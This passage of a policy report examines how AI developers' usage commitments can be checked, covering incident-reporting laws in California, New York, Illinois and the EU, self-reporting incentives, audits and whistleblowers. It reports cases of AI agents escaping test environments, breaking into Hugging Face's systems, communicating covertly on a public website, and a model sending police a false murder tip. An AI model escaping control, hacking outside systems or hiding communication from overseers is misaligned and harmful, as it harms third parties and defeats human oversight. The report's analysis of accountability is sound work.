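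### A model one-page report

This is what the invented developer could publish for a quarter in which it used the three-stage search described earlier.

| Item | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Commitment | Customers may not track individuals without their consent |
| Version of the rule | 1 June 2026; no changes since the last report |
| Total sessions | 100 million |
| Sessions searched | 70 million |
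| Sessions not searched | 20 million under zero data retention; 10 million with logs held by a cloud company |
| Exceptions at start of quarter | 4 |
| Exceptions approved, ended | 2 approved, 1 ended |
| Exceptions at end of quarter | 5 |
| Missing-person searches by police | 3 exceptions, 6,000 sessions; end dates 31 December 2026, 31 March 2027 and 30 June 2027 |
| Foreign intelligence analysis | 1 exception, 30,000 sessions; ends 31 December 2026 |
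| Monitoring ordered by a court | 1 exception, 4,000 sessions; ends 31 March 2027 |
| Customers with adjusted filters but no exception | 12 |
| Confirmed breaches | 51, from 38 customers |
| Type of breach | Tracking a partner or former partner: 29; tracking an employee: 15; other: 7 |
| How the developer found them | Weekly automated search: 49; complaints: 2, both of which the search also found later |
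| Suspected breaches still under review | 6 |
| Test of the search | Caught 729 of 1,000 planted breaches |
| Random check | No breaches in 1 million unflagged sessions |
| Action taken | 31 customers banned, 7 warned |
| Corrections to earlier reports | 2 breaches added to April–June |
| Outside check | Auditor compared the exceptions with the approval log and reread 500 flagged sessions |

A reader can divide 51 by 0.729 to estimate that the searched sessions contained about 70 breaches, or more if real breaches are harder to catch than planted ones. From the random check, the reader can separately conclude with 95 percent confidence that the unflagged sessions contained at most about 210 breaches, if the reviewers recognized every breach they read. Neither figure covers the 30 million sessions that the developer could not search.

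## Incident reports and the laws that require them

An incident report describes a single event, whereas a quarterly count of 51 breaches doesn't show what happened to any one of the people tracked. Laws in the European Union and three American states require, or soon will require, AI developers to send incident reports to the authorities within days. Legislators wrote the American laws to address catastrophes, so a developer that learns of a broken usage commitment usually doesn't have to report it.

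### How to design a reporting system

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) studied how nine American industries report incidents, including aviation, nuclear power, healthcare and pesticides. They identified seven choices that anyone designing such a system has to make: its goal, who sends and receives reports, what type of incident it covers, how close an event must come to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives.

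The goal of an incident reporting system affects most of the other choices in its design. Some systems are meant to help people learn from each other's mistakes, and others to hold someone responsible. Few do both, because people rarely choose to report their mistakes to an agency that can fine them.

The most admired system for learning from incidents is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. NASA runs it because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details from the reports and, with certain exceptions, the aviation regulator can't use them to punish anyone. NASA also runs a version for railways, but only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined. Wei and Heim aren't sure the aviation model would suit AI, where competing developers are reluctant to share technical information and the harms are spread over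 many industries.

Other companies can learn from an incident report with the developer's name removed, but nobody can use it to judge whether that developer kept its commitments. Checking a usage commitment therefore requires a reporting system built for accountability. Wei and Heim warn that under such a system firms may deliberately keep fewer records if they fear the records will end up in court, which would weaken an AI developer's audit trail. In one survey they cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits.

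Compulsory reporting can still improve how companies behave. Wei and Heim cite a study of American laws that made companies report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general. Complaints of identity theft fell by about 10 percent, possibly because firms took more care.

Wei and Heim define an incident as an event that caused harm or could have. Events that could have caused harm but didn't are called near misses, and they are common. In one hospital study, 82 percent of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. A system that accepts only reports of major harm would have received almost none of them.

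The type of incident matters even more for usage commitments. Wei and Heim distinguish safety, security and rights incidents. They found that most safety reporting systems have no way to report a violation of someone's rights. If a man uses a chatbot to track his former wife's movements, she may suffer no injury that such a system covers.

Companies can also exploit a badly drawn threshold. Some state laws used to exempt thefts of encrypted data from reporting, and companies then didn't report thefts in which the encryption key was stolen too. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13 percent.

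Incident reports can come from the developer, which holds the logs, or from victims, users and employees, who may know things that the logs don't contain. Reports of pesticide poisoning in the United States come from farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres, among others. Wei and Heim found that some AI developers have no form for users to report harm.

For serious incidents, they suggest a short notice soon after discovery, followed by the details once the company has investigated. This lets the authorities respond without waiting for an explanation, which may take months for an AI system.

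### California, New York and Illinois

California's law, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and some of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

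- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit the behaviour.

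A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill described the deadline as 15 days from the incident itself, which would have been much stricter. Anthropic, for example, didn't discover until August 2026 that one of its models had broken into outside systems in January.

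New York and Illinois use the same four triggers but allow only 72 hours to report. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the 72 hours can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a developer can't delay reporting by leaving its internal investigation open.

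Illinois passed its law, SB 315, a few months later. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A paper from the GW Regulatory Studies Center describes the three laws as apparently coordinated, with Illinois adding independent audits.

Those annual audits of large developers start in 2028. In a comparison of the laws, METR (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the developer followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. The auditor would check that the developer had published its general restrictions on use, but wouldn't have to check whether customers obeyed them.

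The three states also differ in who receives the reports. In New York, they go to an office within the Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules. In California, they go to the Office of Emergency Services, which has experience with disasters but doesn't normally regulate software companies. In Illinois, they go to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general.

### The European rules

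The EU's AI Act has separate rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models and for providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing.

Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the European AI Office. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. According to METR, the deadline depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Developers must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also explain the root cause and the chain of events, and keep their documentation for at least five years.

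Four articles of the Act matter most for high-risk systems:

- **Article 12** requires the system to log events automatically throughout its life. For systems that identify people at a distance, such as face recognition on street cameras, the log must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result.
- **Article 19** requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months.
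- **Article 26** sets the same minimum for the organization that uses the system, and requires it to tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents. Police forces that use face recognition on recorded footage must also send the authorities an annual report on that use.
- **Article 73** requires the provider to report serious incidents to a national authority within 15 days, or sooner for deaths, widespread infringements and disruption to critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

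OpenAI and Anthropic normally keep the text of API requests for about one month, which is shorter than the six-month period. But Article 12 requires a record of events, which need not include every prompt and answer.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

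A general-purpose chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system under the EU AI Act. If a customer turns one into a tool for monitoring employees, Article 25 makes the customer the provider of a high-risk system. A customer who did this against the developer's rules would therefore be responsible for logging the use and reporting any serious incident.

The table compares the reporting rules. It draws on the legal texts and METR's comparison, as well as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and, for New York's penalty, the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

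| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | No individual reports; anonymized yearly summary for the legislature and governor from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $3 million for repeat violations | No individual reports; anonymized yearly summary for state leaders from 2028 |
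| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours | Emergency agency and attorney general | Similar to California's | No individual reports; anonymized yearly summary for the legislature and governor by 2029; redacted audit reports |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident involving a highly capable general-purpose model | 2 to 15 days | European AI Office | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No duty to publish reports |
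| EU AI Act, Article 73, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2 to 15 days | National authority | Set by each member state | No duty to publish reports |

All three states also require developers to inform the appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

California's maximum penalty of $1 million is small for the companies it covers. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, it is 0.2 percent of that revenue, and the EU could fine a company of that size about fifteen times as much.

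### Why most broken promises don't qualify

The state laws would not require the invented developer to report any of its 100 breaches, even if it found all of them. The table applies the American triggers and those of the EU code to some ways a usage commitment can fail.

| Event | State laws | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| A customer uses the model to learn where a former partner lives | No report | Probably none, unless the harm to her rights is serious |
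| He goes there and injures her | No report | Possibly, as serious harm to health |
| A company uses the model to monitor thousands of employees illegally | No report | Possibly, as serious harm to fundamental rights |
| The developer approves an exception and tells nobody | No report | No report |
| A model under test breaks into another company's systems | None, unless the harm is catastrophic or another trigger applies | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach |

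The case in the second row isn't a critical safety incident, because the customer injured one person, when the threshold is more than 50, and the developer didn't lose control of the model, which did what the customer asked. The 24-hour deadline wouldn't apply even if the developer learned of the danger in advance, because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents.

The EU code covers more because a single death is enough to require a report and because it includes fundamental rights. Still, it may be unclear how much the model contributed to the harm.

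SB 53 requires a developer to publish "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses" of a new frontier model when it releases the model. This gives outsiders a dated copy of the rules they can check against. The developer doesn't have to publish exceptions for particular customers, because those aren't generally applicable.

The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Neither ban would usually cover a false statement about how many customers broke the usage policy. A large developer that wrote a usage commitment into its framework would have to keep it or risk a fine, but the frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, so a promise not to help people stalk each other would not belong there.

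Developers' promises about their own use of AI get slightly more attention. Every three months, large developers must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are confidential and don't have to include the logs behind them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed this itself, though no disclosure rule required it to. The disclosure must have come by 25 July, because Anthropic began its own search two days later and was notifying its testing partner on 27 July. Constantin also reports that OpenAI's agents had been involved in a months-long breakout before the hack.

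California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). There is no sign that the hack killed or injured anyone, or caused anything like $1 billion in damage, which rules out the law's first three triggers. The fourth, a model that deceives its developer, needs no injury, but breaking into another company's systems isn't enough to meet it. It requires deception aimed at the developer's own controls and a material increase in catastrophic risk, and it excludes tests designed to elicit such deception.

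On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or under evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development. The company had once opposed SB 53, and Constantin describes it as the first major AI company to call for changes to the law.

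OpenAI's definition includes near misses, because the conduct only has to be capable of causing the harm. The monitoring duty is also useful, because developers can't report incidents they don't detect. A law like this would probably have covered the Hugging Face hack and some of Anthropic's break-ins. It would not have covered the false murder tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police, because submitting a public form doesn't bypass any security controls. It also would not cover a customer who used a model to track someone.

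Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blamed Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of his broader bill, SB 1047. Newsom signed the narrower SB 53 a year later, but Pho reports that Wiener now says he should have accepted the original. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

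The plans that followed go further than OpenAI's request. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, cites "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. It recommends expanding incident reporting, requiring independent testing during training, development and deployment, and giving the state power to order a dangerous model shut down. These recommendations have not yet become law. Newsom has also signed two laws that could supply the independent checkers. SB 813 sets up a framework for organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

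### SB 53 after one year

California does not appear to have published a count of the incident reports it has received. The Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly summaries from 1 January 2027. If the first summary lists no incidents, that won't show that nothing went wrong, because the year it covers included the Hugging Face hack, Anthropic's four break-ins and a similar breakout that Meta disclosed.

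The summary will also be anonymized and aggregated. Readers may learn that developers reported two incidents, but not which developers or which promises were involved. The public can't request the individual reports either. CalMatters (2025) explains that legislators and the governor may see them, possibly with parts redacted.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step but say California must ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. They also count how the state handles incoming reports among the early decisions that will shape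 its approach for years. One of the writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, was more critical in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It objected that SB 53 holds companies to their own commitments but gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on the three state laws, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

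The Hugging Face case gives some support to both views. The public learned of the hack because OpenAI chose to reveal it, which is the weakness Americans for Responsible Innovation had identified. The case also shows how quickly a detailed list of triggers can go out of date. SB 53 provides for a yearly review of its definitions, but the review covers only which models and companies the law applies to, so changing what counts as a critical safety incident takes a new law. New York's regulator can write rules without waiting for the legislature, so New York may be able to adapt faster.

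### Turning an incident report into evidence about a promise

California's reporting form must have four fields: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. These fields are enough to alert an emergency agency, but a checker would need several more to use the report as evidence about a usage commitment.

| Field to add | What a checker could do with it |
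|---|---|
| Commitment affected, and the version in force | Judge the event by the right rule |
| Any exception that applied | Compare it with the approval log |
| Date of discovery, and who or what found the incident | Test whether the report was on time and whether the developer's own search worked |
| Where the logs are, who holds them and when they will be deleted | Ask for them before they are gone |
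| Hash of the relevant entries, and a log root that covers them | Confirm that nobody has changed the entries since |
| Records searched for similar events, and the results | Judge whether this was an isolated case |
| People and companies notified | Look for confirmation outside the developer |

The form does not include the date of discovery, even though California's 15-day deadline runs from that date. Without it, the state would have to ask the developer when the 15 days began.

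The invented developer might file this report about one of its breaches:

> On 3 August 2026, a customer used our model in 14 sessions to work out a former partner's daily routine. This broke the 1 June 2026 version of our rule against tracking individuals, and no exception applied. Our weekly search found 11 of the sessions on 9 August. We hold their full text and have suspended its deletion. A cloud company holds the other three and will delete them on 2 October unless asked to keep them. The log root we sent to outside witnesses on 4 August covers our 11 entries. We searched the customer's other sessions from the past 30 days and found no more breaches. We banned the customer on 10 August.

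The report doesn't need to include the transcripts or name the person tracked. An auditor with permission to read the 11 sessions can check them against the log root and can ask the cloud company for the other three before October. The report also shows that the developer searched only one customer's sessions from the past month, so the auditor knows what else to ask about.

Suspending deletion is essential. If a developer keeps ordinary text for 30 days, finds a breach on day 20 and takes the full 15 days to report it, related sessions that no classifier flagged may be deleted five days before the report arrives. SB 53's section on incident reports has no rule against this. A 72-hour reporting deadline would leave a week to ask for the text before it is deleted.

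The explanation in a first report may also turn out to be wrong. Anthropic's account of its break-ins changed substantially between July and September. In all three states, a developer that learns more after filing "may file an amended report" but doesn't have to, so an early mistake could remain the official version. The EU code requires updates and a final report, which are better suited to checking a promise.

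Finally, the public summary would have to name the developer and the commitment, perhaps after a delay to protect an investigation.

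## Why self-reports fall short and what can correct them

An incident report is useful only if the developer sends it. Most incident and exception reports are self-reports, in which the developer describes its own conduct and often has good reasons to tell less than it knows.

### When silence is cheaper

A company that cares only about cost will report an event if

*R* < *p* × *C*

where *R* is the cost of reporting, *p* is the chance that someone finds out if the company stays silent, and *C* is the cost of being found out. *R* can include legal fees, bad press and lost customers.

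Suppose a developer has an incident that it must report under California's SB 53. If the law's maximum penalty of $1 million is the only cost of being caught, and the developer thinks it has a 10 percent chance of being caught, then the expected cost of staying silent, *p* × *C*, is $100,000. The developer will report only if reporting costs less than that. If reporting would lose it a $5 million contract, it will stay silent even if it is certain to be caught. At a 10 percent chance of discovery, being caught would have to cost more than $50 million for the developer to report. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report most broken usage commitments, so it adds no penalty for staying silent about them.

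A developer that is caught can face more than the fine in a reporting law. On 15 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack and similar incidents (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state brought the suit under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws and is seeking a court order as well as penalties.

The case also shows how much *p* matters. OpenAI disclosed its part in the hack voluntarily, but the victim already knew about the attack. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims it learned of the hack from Hugging Face. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI later admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, and refused to give the state details of every incident it knew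 about. These are allegations in an open lawsuit, and the total doesn't show how serious each loss of control was. If they are right, OpenAI was more forthcoming about an attack that its victim could have publicized than about the full list of incidents.

Cost doesn't explain everything. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about its model's false murder tip, which they would probably never have traced.

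### Reading silence as bad news

Two economists, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, argued separately in 1981 that buyers should assume the worst about a seller who withholds information. By this argument, customers could learn how many breaches each AI developer has had even if no law required disclosure. Suppose four developers have 0, 20, 40 and 100 breaches, and each knows its own number and can prove it. If all four stay silent, customers will assume that each has the average, 40. The developers with 0 and 20 look better if they disclose, so they do. The average for the two that remain silent is now 70, which gives the developer with 40 a reason to disclose as well. Customers can then work out that the last silent developer has 100.

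The argument fails if customers can't tell whether a silent developer knows its number. Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, showed this in 1985. Suppose that, of 100 developers, 30 have searched their records and found serious breaches, 30 have searched and found none, and 40 have never searched. The 30 that found none publish that result, which leaves 70 silent developers. Only 30 of those, or 43 percent, are hiding breaches they found. Customers should trust a silent developer less than before, but they can't conclude that it has found breaches.

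In Dye's model, some firms happen not to have the information, whereas an AI developer can choose not to have it by not searching. A duty to report what the company discovers therefore works poorly without a duty to search, such as the requirement to monitor models in testing that OpenAI asked California to adopt.

Grossman and Milgrom also assumed that good news is easy to prove, but a developer can't easily prove an absence of breaches.

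### Half of the harm in hospitals

Measuring how much a self-report leaves out requires a separate way to find the events. The inspector general of the US health department did this twice for hospitals. Reviewers identified patients who had been harmed, then checked whether the hospitals' own systems had recorded the harm.

HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) examined a nationally representative sample of patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older Americans. The trade publication Fierce Healthcare reported that all 189 hospitals in the study had incident reporting systems. Those systems captured an estimated 14 percent of the events that harmed these patients. Staff had not considered another 61 percent reportable, and the remaining 25 percent were of a kind that staff commonly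 reported but had not reported this time.

The newer study, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), found 299 harm events among 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the results. In 2023, 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 of the events. They had captured 94 (35 percent) and missed 49 percent, and the reviewers couldn't tell for the remaining 16 percent. Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm, so nobody could assume that the worst cases were in the system.

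Hospitals reported even fewer events to the authorities. They had to report 15 of the 94 captured events to outside bodies and reported five of those, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. They reported another seven events voluntarily.

Staff don't seem to have been hiding most of the missed cases. In 46 percent of them, staff said they hadn't considered the event to be harm, and in 18 percent they said recording it wasn't standard practice. Those explanations are self-reports too, but they fit the inspector general's finding that hospitals often used narrow definitions of harm. An AI developer could undercount in the same way. If a man asks a chatbot why his wife comes home late on Thursdays and then asks about her phone's location history, one reviewer might classify the conversation as relationship advice and another as surveillance.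 The developer needs a written definition, with examples, before reviewers start counting.

### Cruise's missing twenty feet

Cruise, a self-driving taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, filed its report on time but left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit the pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

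Federal rules required Cruise to file a report within a day, describing events before, during and after the crash. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2024), an agreement between Cruise and the US road safety regulator, shows that Cruise left the dragging out of both its one-day report of 3 October and its ten-day report of 11 October. The company first described the dragging in a report on 3 November.

NHTSA discovered the omission by watching a video it had requested from Cruise. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024), Cruise employees tried to show the video during a call on the morning after the crash, but the part with the dragging didn't play, and their spoken summary didn't mention the dragging. Cruise handed over a copy of the video the same day.

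Cruise paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million and a criminal fine of $500,000. It also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. For the next two years, it had to tell the regulator how many vehicles it operated and how far they drove, which let the regulator compare the number of crashes with the amount of driving.

If the regulator had received only Cruise's written account, it would have had nothing to compare it with. Officials who receive California's AI incident reports are in that position, because the form collects a short description and no logs. Requesting the underlying records for every report, or at least for a random selection, would let officials check the descriptions against the evidence.

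### Two reports from the same company

A checker without access to internal records can still compare a company's statements with each other. The EU's Digital Services Act makes this possible for social media. Large platforms must send a record of each moderation decision, such as removing a post, to a public database and must publish periodic summaries.

*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) analyzed all 353 million records that the eight largest platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days and compared them with the platforms' own summaries. It found many inconsistencies, the most at X. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes an especially clear case, in which Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their summaries but no fully automated decisions in their database entries.

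The EU then introduced standard templates for the summaries, starting with the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) repeated the comparison for that period, with 630 million records. All eight platforms still had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Even with 8.5 million businesses and 2 million monthly tourists added, the reported figure is 1.65 times the number of possible users. Google, which owns YouTube, complained in its report that the EU had given no precise guidance on how to count users.

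A common form makes errors easier to find but doesn't prevent them. Comparing the database with the summary also can't reveal decisions that a platform left out of both. The hospital studies avoided this problem by starting from the patients.

### AI companies and their public promises

Sixteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing their models and protecting them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). A company earned a point for each indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met it. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, 480 scores in all. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

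The average score was about 53 percent, ranging from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Every company published what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only Anthropic showed that it had a program for detecting insider threats.

A company with a low score may still have kept its commitments. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish evidence, and some have good reasons to keep security measures secret. High scores can also mislead. Many of the fourteen companies with full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images got them because they made no models that produce either. The scores are therefore a better measure of how much companies disclose about their commitments than of how well they keep them. Wang and colleagues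 recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and suggest a public report after, for example, six months.

A more precise promise is easier to check. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet SB 53 and other rules. The framework sets out risk tiers in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In September, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had committed to placing each new model in a tier from one to three in every category, but then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

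OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under a different document, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to serious risks. When OpenAI published the newer framework, it said the document applied relevant parts of that approach to specific legal requirements. The Midas Project objects that the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control, the danger that the summer's escaped agents had made most prominent.

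Anyone can confirm that the published reports on the three models contain no tiers, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned tiers privately. The company could also argue that its framework doesn't require it to publish them. OpenAI and the Midas Project had a similar dispute in February over the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected the Midas Project's reading of the Preparedness Framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". A developer that both writes a promise and decides what it means can report full compliance in good faith. For a usage commitment, the developer could reduce this problem by publishing worked examples of breaches before any dispute arises.

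### Why an honest developer may look worse

Suppose one developer has 100 breaches, finds 90 and reports them all. A second has 300 but barely searches, so it finds and reports only 30. A customer who picks the developer with fewer reported breaches will pick the one with three times as many actual breaches.

HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* found that a quarter of Medicare patients suffered harm in October 2018, compared with 27 percent ten years earlier. Over the same decade, the share of harm that hospitals' systems captured rose from 14 percent to at least 35 percent. Part of that rise came from a change of method, since the newer study counted other surveillance systems as well as incident reports. Even so, someone who saw only the hospitals' own records could have wrongly concluded that care had become far more dangerous.

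Whether the developer or an outsider found each event first is a better sign of the developer's honesty than the number of events it reports. If a developer reports 90 breaches and discovered 85 of them itself, its search is working and it is willing to publish the results. A report of only five breaches is a bad sign if journalists or victims had already revealed all of them. Reports of trivial events are also reassuring, because a company that was hiding things would be unlikely to publish them.

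### Auditors who choose their own records

An auditor with access to the logs can look for events that the developer left out of its own reports. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish audits of the model itself, the systems around it, and the way the company makes decisions. Audits of the surrounding systems are the most useful for usage commitments because they include checking whether the logs capture the relevant interactions and whether anyone acts on what monitoring finds. Gomez and colleagues expect these audits to cost less than tests of models because ordinary IT auditors already have many of the skills. They found that outside checks of AI companies were still mostly limited to models and security certificates.

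A company can safely show internal auditors more than it would show an outside firm, but people may doubt that internal auditors are independent. Gomez and colleagues describe a mixed arrangement in which a chief auditor inside the company reports to the board and brings in outside specialists, with different levels of access to sensitive material. They also describe secure rooms where auditors can examine material. Timing also matters because major model releases are about 110 days apart, according to the paper, so three models could come out between annual audits.

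Even a capable and independent auditor can miss most of an event if the company decides which records to hand over. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI gave information to two outside groups, METR and Redwood. In a letter to the company, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and provided data from only one week of the agents' activity. Other researchers, without access to OpenAI's logs, then found nearly 20,000 public posts on an abandoned German website, where agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had been communicating for weeks. Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had refused the auditors anything, so his letter is evidence of a concern, not of what happened.

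An audit agreement should therefore let the auditor choose which dates, customers and types of record to examine, and publish a list of every request the company refused.

Governments can also compel a company to hand over evidence. In September 2026, California served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). But in its lawsuit, the state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An investigator can have the legal right to see records long before actually seeing them, so a demand to preserve the records should come first.

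### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about events that never reached a log, or about a decision not to search one. Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI staff member who told *Time* that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". That was two months before California alleged more than 80 losses of control. Although the remark didn't prove anything, it gave investigators a reason to ask for a list of incidents as well as the file on one hack.

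SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees who report certain dangers, but its special protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These staff must be reporting either a danger that comes from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

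Suppose an account manager at the invented developer discovers that the company has approved 40 exceptions to its tracking rule but published only five. She isn't responsible for managing catastrophic risk, and the false number doesn't create such a risk. California's general whistleblower law might protect her if she reasonably believed that the company was breaking another law, for example by misleading its customers. She would have to judge whether it was before she spoke up, probably without a lawyer. A developer could remove the doubt by promising in its employment contracts not to punish anyone who reports a broken usage commitment to its auditor.

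Her report would also be much easier to verify if it pointed to a record. An auditor would struggle to check "We have more exceptions than we admit," but could ask for a specific entry if she gave the date of one missing approval and the customer's name. The developer couldn't delete that entry from a tamper-evident log without leaving evidence.

### Rewards for prompt reports

A regulator can also give companies a financial reason to report their own violations. In 1994, the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed charging people who report themselves slightly less than they could expect to pay by staying silent. With a $1 million fine and a 10 percent chance of discovery, the expected fine for silence is $100,000, so the regulator could charge $90,000 to a company that reports itself. Breaking the rule would cost almost as much as before, so the fine would deter violations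 almost as well. The regulator wouldn't have to investigate companies that confess, and could spend the money it saves on finding violators that stay silent.

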